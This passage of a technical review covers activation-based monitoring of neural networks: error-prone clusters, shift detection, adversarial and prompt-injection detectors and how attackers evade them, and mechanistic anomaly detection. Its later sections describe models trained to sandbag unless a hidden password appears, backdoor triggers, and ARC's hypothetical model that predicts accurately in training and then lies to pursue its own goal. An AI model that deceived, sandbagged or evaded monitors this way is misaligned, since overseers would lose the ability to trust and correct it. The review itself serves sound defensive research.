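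The set-up made it hard to find an error-prone region. Each hallucinated response contributed vectors from only the five layers whose attention (the weight given to earlier tokens) best matched the hallucinated words, while every other response contributed vectors from all 32 layers. With equal numbers of hallucinated and other responses, only 5 of every 37 vectors, or 14%, would come from hallucinations. Vectors from different layers also differ for reasons unrelated to truth. In the team's plot, they form a horn that follows the order of the layers, so the clusters probably reflect the layers more than the answers. If two clusters contain layers often selected for hallucinated responses, that alone would raise their hallucination rates.

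The labels add further noise, since GPT-4.1 was right only 75% of the time on a standard hallucination test. The study is therefore weak evidence that such clusters don't exist. With their detector, Zhu and colleagues compared true and false answers at the same layer and found states that were more common in the false ones. A fairer test would cluster activations from the same layer and token position in every response, then measure each cluster's hallucination rate on new claims.

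The same experiment revealed an error-prone region without any clustering. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on 24% of the false claims when they had no citation and on 64% when they had a randomly chosen fake one. Among the two smaller models, the rate rose from 35% to 53% for Mistral-7B and from 62% to 78% for Falcon-7B. Mao and colleagues could test this kind of input directly because they already suspected that fake citations would cause errors. A cluster graph is most useful for finding weaknesses that nobody has thought to test.

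## Distribution shift

An error rate measured on a reference set describes how a model handles similar inputs, but real inputs keep changing. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts to language models differ markedly over time and between user groups and regions. A monitor has activations for every new input long before anyone checks the model's answer, so a graph built from the reference set might reveal such changes early.

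### Kinds of shift

Some distribution shifts change only the proportions of familiar kinds of input. For example, a review classifier that used to receive 5% Spanish reviews may start to receive 40%, all of kinds already in the reference set. Other shifts introduce a familiar class in a new style, like the cartoon dog, or a new class, like the airplane.

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs near or far depending on how much they resemble the reference set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured this resemblance with CLIP vectors. Pictures of house numbers were at a middle distance from one collection of small photographs and far from another.

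Detecting a single anomalous input is also a different problem from detecting a shift in the whole input stream. One airplane image among 10,000 cat images barely changes the stream's overall distribution. A surge in Spanish reviews changes it a lot, even if the stream already included some Spanish reviews.

Not all of these changes cause errors. *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (Liu, Lu and Zhang, 2020) distinguishes a change in which inputs arrive from a change in which answers are right for them. A model may still answer every input correctly if only the inputs change, but it can go wrong on inputs that look the same as before if the right answers change. For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election, but a model that hasn't been updated produces the same activations for the question, so no score based on activations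 alone can detect this kind of shift.

### Scoring one input

A cluster graph gives three scores for a new input: its distance from the nearest cluster centre, whether it falls outside every cluster, and how few reference inputs share its cluster. These scores can disagree. Suppose the activation vectors are single numbers and the reference set forms two clusters, one running from −4 to 4 around a centre at 0, the other from 9 to 11 around a centre at 10. A new input at 12 is closer to its nearest centre than one at 3 is (2 away rather than 3), yet it lies outside both clusters, while the input at 3 lies inside the first. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) builds a detector on the second of these ideas, using boxes drawn around clusters of activations.

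Landing in a sparse node is the weakest of these signs because ordinary inputs often do so too, just as ordinary pictures often follow rare cluster paths. Inputs from a new class can also land in a crowded node, as the dogs did when their vectors overlapped with those of the cats.

Two older scores need no graph. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the nearest class centre in units of the data's own spread:

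$$D^2(x) = \min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the entries vary and how they vary together. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an input 2 away from the centre gets a squared distance of 1 in the first direction and 16 in the second. The usual version pools $\Sigma$ over all classes, so it doesn't correct for one class being more spread out than another. It also requires estimating many values, since $\Sigma$ has 32,896 distinct entries for 256 activations.

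*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every activation vector to length 1 and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest reference input, without assuming that classes have a regular shape. For example, ignoring the scaling, if the reference inputs are at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and k is 2, a new input at 5 scores 3, the distance to its second-nearest neighbour, and one at 12 scores 8. Using the second neighbour rather than the first prevents a single stray reference input from making an odd input look normal. The method sets its threshold using only familiar data, for example by accepting 95% of it.

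Both scores are closely related to cluster graphs. Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a graph with one node per class and no edges, and the k-th neighbour distance is the length of the longest edge a new input would have in a k-nearest-neighbour graph. A more elaborate graph is only worth using if it improves on these scores.

All of these scores are limited by the features that the network computes. Li and colleagues argue that only a few of those features help to recognise any particular kind of unfamiliar input, and that nobody can tell which ones without examples of it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the nearest-neighbour score detected ink marks on images with an AUROC of 0.84 when the marks resembled the region that the model relies on, but only 0.62 when they looked different from it. For Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC fell from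 0.80 to 0.52. The drop was much smaller for colour charts than for ink marks.

### Counting visits to each node

To detect a change in the mix, a monitor can count how many recent inputs land in each node and compare the counts with the reference shares. Suppose a graph has three nodes with 60%, 30% and 10% of the reference inputs, and that 200 new inputs divide 40%, 30% and 30%. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts $O$ and the expected counts $E$, each divided by the expected count:

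$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

| Node | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 13.3 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 80.0 |

The total is 93.3. With three nodes, chance alone produces a value above 5.99 in only 5% of batches, and a value of at least 93.3 less than once in 10<sup>20</sup>. This test treats the reference shares as exact. If they come from a sample of 2,000, a test that allows for error in both samples gives 74.0, still far above 5.99. A shift of five points, to 55%, 30% and 15%, would give 5.8, so 200 inputs are barely enough to detect it.

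This can happen without any single input looking odd. All 60 inputs in node C could lie near its centre, surrounded by reference inputs. A distance detector that flags 5% of reference inputs in every node will flag about 10 of the 200 inputs both before and after the shift.

The effect on errors depends on the error rates of the nodes that grow and shrink. If the model's error rates in A, B and C are 2%, 5% and 20%, the shift raises its overall error rate from 4.7% to 8.3%. If the rates of A and C are swapped, the overall rate falls from 13.7% to 10.1%. The chi-square value is 93.3 in both cases.

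In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of counting on small language models that choose from a list of options. They changed the mix of topics in a stream of news stories, with imbalances of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. A chi-square test on windows of 50 answers detected 95% to 99% of shifts that detectors based on confidence and on distances between activations missed. They set the alarm threshold by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams would raise a false alarm. A monitor that instead repeats a 5% test on every batch accumulates false alarms.

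But the test counted the model's answers, not its activation clusters. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) had already proposed this, partly because comparing two samples directly becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) likewise got their best results by using a trained classifier to reduce the dimensions before comparing the samples. To add anything, then, a cluster graph has to detect changes within a class, which counting answers would miss. The hair-colour classifier had one group of "blond" images with warm backgrounds and another with black or white ones. If users switched from one group to the other, the share of "blond" answers could stay constant while the node counts changed completely.

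The accuracy of counting inputs per node depends on how the nodes divide the data. Liu, Lu and Zhang used a version of k-means that keeps clusters similar in size, then compared 2,000 reference inputs with 200 new ones. The shifts were slight, such as a move of 0.3 standard deviations in one of two dimensions. Their method missed 59% of these shifts and ordinary k-means missed 66%, with false-alarm rates of 4% and 3% respectively. On tests built from real data, with 500 to 1,000 new inputs, their method missed 33%. Increasing the reference set to 5,000 hardly helped with the slight shifts, so the small number of new inputs was probably the main limit. Counting can also miss shifts because a node's count stays the same if it gains as many inputs on one side as it loses on the other.

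A common rule of thumb is that the test needs at least five expected inputs per node, so a batch of 200 inputs allows at most 40 nodes. The test also assumes that each input is counted once, but Mapper puts some inputs in several nodes, so the monitor must first assign each input to a single node.

*COMPASS* (2026), a method for updating multilingual language models, uses a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between cluster shares, to decide when a language needs new training. For the three nodes above, the divergence is 0.036. It would be the same for 20 inputs or 20,000 with these shares, so it measures the size of the shift but not how likely the shift is to be due to chance. *COMPASS* therefore tunes a threshold for each language by experiment.

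### What edges add to distances

Edges could in principle distinguish two inputs that are equally far from the nearest cluster centre, but in a Mapper graph they only roughly indicate what the distance to the k-th nearest reference input measures directly. An input halfway between two connected nodes may be an ordinary borderline case, while one halfway between two unconnected nodes may lie in a gap with no reference inputs. In a Mapper graph, an edge connects two nodes that share reference inputs. If those shared inputs lie near the new one, its k-th neighbour distance will be small. In an empty gap, that distance will be large.

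*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) comes closest to testing what edges add. It supplements four distance scores with information about an input's path from layer to layer, and measures how many unfamiliar inputs are wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. All four scores improved 1.8 to 6.0 times as much on inputs far from the familiar data as on inputs near it. Near inputs often follow the usual path of some familiar class, so the path is less useful for detecting them. The score that already combined several layers gained almost nothing on near inputs, improving in 74 of 152 cases. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from using more layers, which doesn't require clusters or edges.

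The good results for rare cluster paths and the mixed ones for LUNA's transitions don't show whether the edges help either, since neither test compared the same clusters with real and scrambled edges. That comparison still seems to be missing for shift detection, and there is reason to expect it to show little benefit. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with a more complex detector that uses local structure, on the activations of large pretrained models. The performance gap between them closed as the models grew. If a single overall distance does as well as a detailed local method, a map of local neighbourhoods can add little to detection, though it may still help a person understand what has changed.

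### The topology of unfamiliar inputs

Some detectors use the shape of a graph rather than distances within it. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) does this with BERT's attention maps, which record how much weight each token gives to every other token. BERT has 144 attention heads, each with its own map. The method turns each map into a graph that connects the tokens of one text, rather than clusters of activations, and in which strong attention means a short distance. It then uses persistent homology to measure the range of distances over which the graph's clumps, loops and higher-dimensional holes persist. Twelve summary numbers per head give 1,728 numbers for each text.

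The reference set was political and entertainment news from HuffPost. The table gives the AUROC when each text is scored by its distance to the fifth-nearest reference text. That distance is computed from these topological numbers or from BERT's standard embedding (the final vector of a marker token at the start of the text). Fine-tuning here means training BERT to tell the two news categories apart.

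| Unfamiliar text | Topology | Embedding | Topology, fine-tuned | Embedding, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (far) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news (near) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| HuffPost business news (same source) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Mahalanobis distance gave the same pattern. Pollano and colleagues conclude that the topological numbers reflect structure more than meaning. The film reviews detected most confidently from these numbers included one full of dots and another that listed laughs and yawns separated by asterisks. The embedding, by contrast, placed film reviews near entertainment news about films.

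Text length may explain part of the success on film reviews. One of the summary numbers is the entropy of the clumps' lifetimes, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of clumps that merge. In the paper's example, an eight-word headline plus BERT's two markers, the highest possible entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 9, or 3.17, and the measured value is 3.11, so the entropy mostly reflects the number of words. The paper doesn't include a detector that only counts words, which would have been a useful comparison.

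*Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examined activation vectors themselves, using a ResNet-18 and batches of up to 150 images. It paired MNIST's handwritten digits with the related EMNIST set, and CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, both sets of small photographs. A trained network tends to simplify the shape of familiar data, so clumps and loops in the cloud of vectors vanish soon after they appear. They lasted longer on average for unfamiliar images.

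This finding applies to batches, so a monitor could use it only if unfamiliar inputs arrived together. It may also reflect how spread out the points are. The lifetimes of clumps equal the lengths of the edges in the shortest tree that connects all the points, so doubling the size of the cloud doubles every lifetime. The average distance between neighbours might separate the batches just as well. According to the paper, Mapper had not yet been tested for this purpose.

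*Topological Uncertainty* (2021) analyzes each input separately, using graphs of the network's neurons and connections. The method beat its baseline on images but worked better on graph data.

### Activations against outputs

Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar inputs now cover dozens of scores, and none performs best in every case. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares its own score with 16 existing ones on five image classifiers, each tested with eight sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUROC for some of these scores.

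| Score | Based on | Lowest of five | Highest of five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Output | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Highest raw class score | Output | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Activations | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis | Activations | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to length 1 | Activations | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| CORE | Both | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

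The plain distance scores are erratic, unlike the output scores. On a Vision Transformer, the nearest-neighbour score was 0.45, which is worse than guessing, when the reference set had only about 13 pictures per class. It rose to 0.78 with the full training set. A monitor that builds its cluster graph from a similarly small trusted reference set could fail in the same way.

CORE splits the activation vector into the part that determines the raw score of the predicted class and the remainder. It checks whether the remainder points in the usual direction for that class, then adds the result to a confidence score computed from all the raw class scores. The confidence score and the remainder each averaged 0.81 alone, and combined they averaged 0.85. Yang and colleagues describe the failures of the two parts as approximately independent, which is a little strong given correlations of 0.30 and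 0.40. Still, these results are good evidence that, for unfamiliar inputs, activations contain information that the confidence score lacks. CORE extracts this information using one average direction per class, without a graph.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications. On convolutional networks, scores based on logits (the raw class values) worked best for unfamiliar inputs close to the familiar data. Scores that use the geometry of the activations became more competitive for inputs farther from it. On Vision Transformers, the leading scores at every distance included ones that measure how badly a few main directions of the familiar data reconstruct an input's activation vector. For ordinary misclassifications, scores based on the output probabilities did best on both types of network.

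A detector's performance also depends on how the model was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. The interaction between detector and model explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of detector or model alone. Several leading detectors did best on the standard version of the network, on which their designers had probably developed them. For models with more elaborate training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances and activation statistics.

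### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors confuse unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the model gets wrong. The table compares three scores. GRAM uses statistics of the activations from many layers.

| Score | Unfamiliar against familiar and right | Unfamiliar against familiar and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.91 | 0.68 |
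| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Output confidence is low for many familiar images that the model misclassifies, so a monitor that uses it often flags them as unfamiliar. This hurts the detection of shift but helps the detection of wrong answers. By contrast, GRAM, the best detector of shift in the table, is no better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images.

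The language models that Saeed and colleagues studied show both mismatches. One set of requests, many of which matched none of the specific options, was unfamiliar but easy for the models. Some knowledge questions resembled the reference data, yet the models answered them wrongly and with high confidence. An early version of the system used distance from the reference set to predict errors. It learned that answers to distant inputs were probably wrong, which was true of customer requests with many possible intents but not of the easy set. Saeed and colleagues therefore removed distance from the risk score and used it only to choose how cautious the threshold should be, which made little difference.

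A shift alarm is therefore a reason to check the model's answers on the new inputs. A cluster graph can reduce the labeling this requires. In the three-node example, node C contributes 80 of the 93.3 points, so a person could label a few dozen recent inputs from that node and measure the error rate there, instead of labeling a sample of the whole stream.

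## Adversarial inputs

Ordinary distribution shift is unplanned. Customers who start writing reviews in Spanish aren't trying to evade a detector, so one that flags 90% of those reviews this week will probably flag about 90% next week. An attacker, however, can choose the next input after learning which earlier ones the detector caught. A fixed attacker produces inputs without taking the detector into account, while an informed attacker knows about the detector and looks for inputs that will get past it.

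An attacker can change an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make the classifier give it another label. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), for example, lets its simulated attackers change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. In text, every replaced word is visible, so many attacks on language models add text instead. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads on a user's behalf.

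### Where attacked inputs end up

If an attacker alters a photo of a dog so that a classifier labels it "cat", the photo's activation vector in the last hidden layer must lie on the cat side of the decision boundary, because the classifier computes its answer from that layer. Photos of real cats produce vectors in only a small part of that side, so the altered photo's vector could lie among them or elsewhere on the cat side.

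The vector may move outside the regions where normal inputs lie. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) lists an abnormal distance from harmless data among the properties that leading detectors use. The photo would then have unusually long edges in a nearest-neighbour graph and fit no existing node in a cluster graph. Simple distance scores would probably detect it just as well.

Alternatively, the vector may move to a position among those of real cats. Its edges would then be short and its neighbours would all be cats, so a graph of the last layer would show nothing unusual. Earlier layers might still place the photo near dogs, so a monitor would have to track the photo's position from layer to layer.

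### Persistent homology

Some early evidence on this question comes from persistent homology, which links points over larger and larger distances and tracks the clusters and loops that appear and vanish. When three points are all linked, the triangle between them counts as filled in.

For example, four points could be the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and a fifth could lie 3 units to the right of the bottom right corner.

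| Linking distance | What happens | Clusters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No links yet | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | The sides of the square link its corners | 2 | 1 |
| 2.83 | The diagonals appear and fill in the square | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | The fifth point joins | 1 | 0 |

The output is a barcode, with one bar for each cluster and loop. The loop's bar runs from 2 to 2.83. The cluster bars all start at 0; three end at 2, one ends at 3, and the last never ends because one cluster always remains. A long bar suggests real structure, while a short one may be an accident of sampling.

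Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to graphs whose nodes are a network's neurons. For a given image, the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the product of the source neuron's activation and the connection's weight. They added edges from strongest to weakest and recorded which groups of neurons formed and merged, but did not record loops.

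They then trained a second classifier to predict an image's class from these groups and their lifetimes. On 2,000 attacked images of digits or clothing, it identified the true class 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the network and the data, even though the network itself had misclassified them. In Gebhart and colleagues' account, an attack's changes flow along the original image's own structures and alter the result in later layers. They conclude that the attack doesn't activate the structures that normally represent the wrong class.

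This is evidence against the idea that an attacked image of a dog resembles a cat throughout the network. It is weaker evidence about the last hidden layer, because the graph begins at the pixels. An attacked image has almost the same pixels as the original, so the second classifier might recover the true class from the first layer's edges alone. Comparing it with a classifier trained on raw pixels would show how much the deeper groups contribute.

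The two classifiers in this experiment could also serve as a rough detector that flags an image whenever they disagree. For one digit network, the second classifier recovered the true class of 70% of attacked images, so the detector would catch at least that many. On clean digits, the network was right 97.6% of the time and the second classifier 89.3%, so they must disagree on between 8% and 13% of them, which is a high false-alarm rate for a monitor.

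### A small graph around one image

*MARGIN* (2017) found that two statistical scores separated harmless from attacked images better when they accounted for each image's neighbours in a graph. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) built a separate graph around each new image and trained a network to classify that graph.

The reference set contains ordinary images and an attacked copy of each. For a new image, the method finds the five nearest reference images in the last hidden layer, then the five nearest to each of those, which gives up to 30 neighbours. It links the new image to all of them, and links two neighbours to each other if they are closer than a cut-off fitted to the data. A graph attention network then processes this graph. In each of four rounds, every node combines its own numbers with a weighted average of its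 neighbours' numbers, using weights learned in training. The final layers then classify the whole graph as normal or attacked.

The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, for five standard attack algorithms. The third column shows results for a detector trained only on a different attack, Carlini-Wagner. The last column shows results for deep k-nearest neighbours, which uses every layer.

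| Attack | Graph, trained on this attack | Graph, trained on another attack | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| PGD | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Square | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Boundary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The graph detector was excellent on some unseen attacks and barely better than chance on others. Its result for unseen PGD attacks also depended on the data, with 0.90 on ImageNet and 0.69 on STL-10, a smaller set of photographs. The last column is evidence against monitoring earlier layers. If attacked images kept their true neighbours in those layers, comparing neighbours at every layer should have worked well. That comparison did somewhat better on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89.

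Abusnaina and colleagues also tested whether the edges matter, by changing them while choosing neighbours the same way. The table shows the two fixed attacks for which the fitted edges helped most.

| Edges | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Every pair | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Fitted cut-off | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Most of the information seems to come from which reference images are nearby. Ordinary nearest-neighbour edges were no better than linking every pair, while edges with a fitted cut-off added 4 and 9 points over no edges. This is fairly good evidence that edges can help, but the team tuned those fitted edges for the task.

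Without the attacked copies in the reference set, the fitted graph lost at most 6 points. The plain nearest-neighbour graph was affected more, and on ImageNet its AUROC for Carlini-Wagner attacks fell from 0.79 to 0.50, which is chance. A monitor whose reference set contains only trusted inputs could therefore still use the fitted graph, though it would need attacked examples to train the classifier.

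The test was easier than real use because the team discarded every image that the classifier got wrong without an attack, so the detector never had to distinguish an attacked image from an ordinary mistake. The comparison also left out output confidence.

In a further test, the attacker knew how the detector worked but didn't have its fitted parameters. The detector's AUROC was 0.84 on CIFAR-10, 0.86 on ImageNet and 0.91 on STL-10. In a t-SNE plot, this attacker's CIFAR-10 images overlap considerably with the normal clusters. Such plots distort distances, but the overlap suggests that the two hypotheses partly describe different attackers. Attacked inputs may lie outside the normal regions mainly when the attacker has no reason to keep them inside.

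*Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) derives a sparse graph for each image from how much the parts of each layer contributed to the answer, and compares three quantities from this graph with those of the training set. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses altered copies of the input instead of reference images, and reports better detection than earlier methods, particularly against informed attackers.

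The graph in *GraphRectify* has only four nodes, one for each of four stages of the network, and the similarity between two stages sets the weight of the edge between them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed the method because a detector built on one network's activations stops working when someone replaces the network. They kept the trained graph classifier and adapted only the part that supplies its input. Against attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together, this gave a higher overall AUROC than training a new detector, although a new detector remained competitive when data were very scarce. However, the method requires running the old network alongside the new one.

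### Attacked prompts as a cloud

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applied persistent homology to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Phi-3-medium, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. It covered two kinds of attack. The first was indirect prompt injection, using about 62,000 examples that each combine a user's request with a block of retrieved text. In the attacked examples, the retrieved text contains a second task. The other was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The team trained Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama 3 to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password, a hidden trigger planted in training.

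Each prompt becomes one point, the activation vector of its last token at a chosen layer. For each layer, the team drew 64 clouds of 4,096 normal prompts and 64 of 4,096 attacked ones. They computed a barcode for every cloud and summarised it in 41 numbers, such as the number of loops and the average distance at which clusters merge. After removing numbers that largely duplicated others, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two kinds of cloud apart.

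With prompt injection, the clusters in attacked clouds generally merged at larger distances. These clouds had fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. In the middle layer of Mistral 7B, they had about 155 fewer loops on average. Fay and colleagues call this change "topological compression", which is slightly confusing because the attacked points are more spread out. There were exceptions. Attacked clouds had more loops in the last layer of Phi-3-mini and shorter-lived loops in the last layer of Mixtral. In the largest Llama, the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others.

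The classifier separated normal from attacked clouds perfectly in all six models, at every layer tested. It also performed perfectly on sandbagging, but the change in shape was less consistent. In Mistral's later layers the change reversed, with loops appearing at larger distances when the password was present.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Sixty-four clouds of 4,096 prompts would need 262,144 prompts to avoid overlap, several times as many as the injection collection contains, so the test clouds must share many prompts with the training clouds. The classifier may also be responding to some other difference between the two collections, since any two sets of prompts with different contents might form clouds of different shapes.

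Combining thousands of prompts into one cloud makes a tiny difference easy to detect. Suppose an attack raises some score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUROC would be 0.53 for single prompts, which is almost useless, but 0.76 for averages over 100 prompts and above 0.9999 for averages over 4,096. This only works if every prompt in the cloud is an attack. If 1% were attacks and the rest were normal, the AUROC for clouds of 4,096 would fall to 0.52.

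Barcodes don't behave exactly like averages, and Fay and colleagues found that smaller clouds, of 100 prompts each, were enough for perfect classification in the middle and last layers of Mistral. But each of those clouds contained only normal prompts or only attacked ones.

For comparison, the team gave linear classifiers Mistral's vectors for single prompts. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, was right 99.5% of the time at the first layer and 100% from the eighth layer on. The paper compares these figures with the perfect accuracy on clouds, but classifying single prompts is harder and is the task a monitor usually faces. On these data, a simple classifier does it almost perfectly without topology. Fay and colleagues mainly want to explain how attacked activations differ, and the barcodes are more useful for that.

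### Flagging a single prompt

Adding a new prompt to a cloud of 4,096 normal ones will usually change the barcode very little, so a monitor would learn little more from the change than from measuring the prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour directly. In the five-point example, adding the fifth point to the square creates one new bar, which ends at 3, the distance to that point's nearest neighbour, and leaves the loop unchanged.

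A better option is to build a cloud from a single prompt. Fay and colleagues made each neuron a point whose coordinates are its activations in two consecutive layers. If a layer changed nothing, all the points would lie on a diagonal line, so loops can form only where some neurons depart from it. They compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked prompts. In Mistral, attacked prompts had less loop structure than clean ones in early layers and more in later layers. Randomly reordering the neurons removed this difference, so it depends on how each neuron changes between layers. In Phi-3-mini, however, clean prompts had more loop structure throughout. These are differences between averages, and Fay and colleagues give no detection rate for single prompts.

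They also measured how evenly each prompt's 30 nearest neighbours spread out in different directions. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than normal for injected instructions that the model carried out or ignored, and less even for those it refused. A score that separates refused attacks from successful ones would be valuable, because the successful ones are the danger. But this result also concerns averages, and the team chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference.

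In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, an ACL student workshop paper, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) made a separate barcode for each prompt from a model's attention heads. The points are the prompt's tokens, and two tokens are close if the model gives one a lot of attention when processing the other. They compared restaurant and business reviews with and without a prefix meant to make a model underperform, and programming tasks with and without a malicious instruction placed before them. They used six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2, and 20 to 50 prompts per condition.

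With the underperformance prefix, loops were shorter-lived, and their number peaked at a linking distance of about 0.011 instead of 0.013. With the malicious instruction, loops fell within a narrower range but weren't always short-lived. Tsai and colleagues also describe their results as topological compression, although the loops in Fay and colleagues' clouds appeared later and lasted longer. Both findings can be right, because one concerns tokens within a prompt and the other concerns many prompts, but neither confirms the other.

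The prefix's length may explain much of the change in the reviews, since a longer prompt has more points and divides the model's attention among more tokens. A harmless prefix of the same length would be a useful control. Most of the models don't generate text, so a prefix can't make them write worse answers, and the paper's sample outputs are illustrations rather than results. The study therefore measures how attack-like wording changes attention, whether or not the attack would work. It doesn't include a detector, so it doesn't show how often such barcodes would identify an attacked prompt.

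### What a detection rate promises

A detection rate is an average over the attacks that the testers chose. It predicts reasonably well how often a detector will catch people who reuse those attacks unchanged on similar inputs. Stopping them has some value, but the rate is a poor guide to how the detector will perform against anyone else. Changing the training attack reduced the latent neighbourhood graph's AUROC on PGD from 0.91 to 0.63. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that detectors that do well on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who know about them.

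A claim that a detector withstands informed attackers also depends on what those attackers knew. Fay and colleagues tested their barcodes on prompt injections from a public competition, some of them written to evade another activation-based detector. The attacked cloud had 4 loops, compared with 12 in the clean one, but it also had fewer points (50 compared with 64), and fewer points tend to form fewer loops. More importantly, the competitors were trying to evade other defences, so they did not adapt their attacks to the barcodes.

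Even an accurate detection rate applies to a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. If a detector catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. One who learns from each failure could do better. If the monitor blocks the sender at the first alarm, the chance falls to 10%, because the attacker has to get through on the first attempt. Opening another account would give the attacker another try.

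## Mechanistic anomalies

A thermometer in a cold store sends its reading to an office. The reading is normally 4°C because the air is at 4°C. One day a worker leaves the door open and hides the mistake by packing the thermometer in ice. The office still receives the usual 4°C, but the reading now comes from the ice instead of the air.

A model's output can also look right for the wrong reason. Paul Christiano described this problem in ARC's 2022 essay on the diamond and the cameras. The definition uses a function $f$ that measures some property of the model's output, such as whether the predicted picture shows the diamond. On a trusted set, $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and certain processes inside the model explain that variation. A new input $x^*$ is a mechanistic anomaly if the same processes leave much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ unexplained.

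A rare input or a wrong answer is not necessarily a mechanistic anomaly. A reading of 15°C after a power failure is rare, and a thermometer that always reads a degree too low is wrong, but in both cases the thermometer is working in its usual way. The thermometer in ice is an anomaly even if the air happens to be at 4°C and the reading is therefore correct.

Mechanistic anomaly detection appeals to AI safety researchers mainly because it might catch deception. ARC describes a model that predicts accurately in training only because it concludes that its survival depends on accuracy. Later, it gives false predictions to further its own goal. Its training outputs would not reveal the problem, but a detector might flag the first false prediction because it came from a different process than the accurate ones.

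"The normal reason" is usually a mixture of reasons, so ARC proposes a cautious rule. Suppose four reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe. The people who collected the data believe that tampering accounts for at most 1% of these cases, but they don't know which reason is tampering. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The rule flags a new input if even one such set fails to explain it. The three most common reasons cover 99.5%, so the rule flags every input that depends on the fourth, whether or not it is harmless.

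### From mechanisms to clusters

ARC wanted to find formal explanations of a model's behaviour and check whether they still apply to a new input. It had no general method for this when the essay appeared, and most experiments have looked for unusual activations instead. This works only if different mechanisms produce activations that differ enough to tell apart despite harmless variation, and the trusted data cover all the normal mechanisms.

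Researchers mostly test methods for detecting mechanistic anomalies on backdoors, because with backdoors they know which mechanism produced each output. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a checkerboard that makes a classifier answer "airplane".

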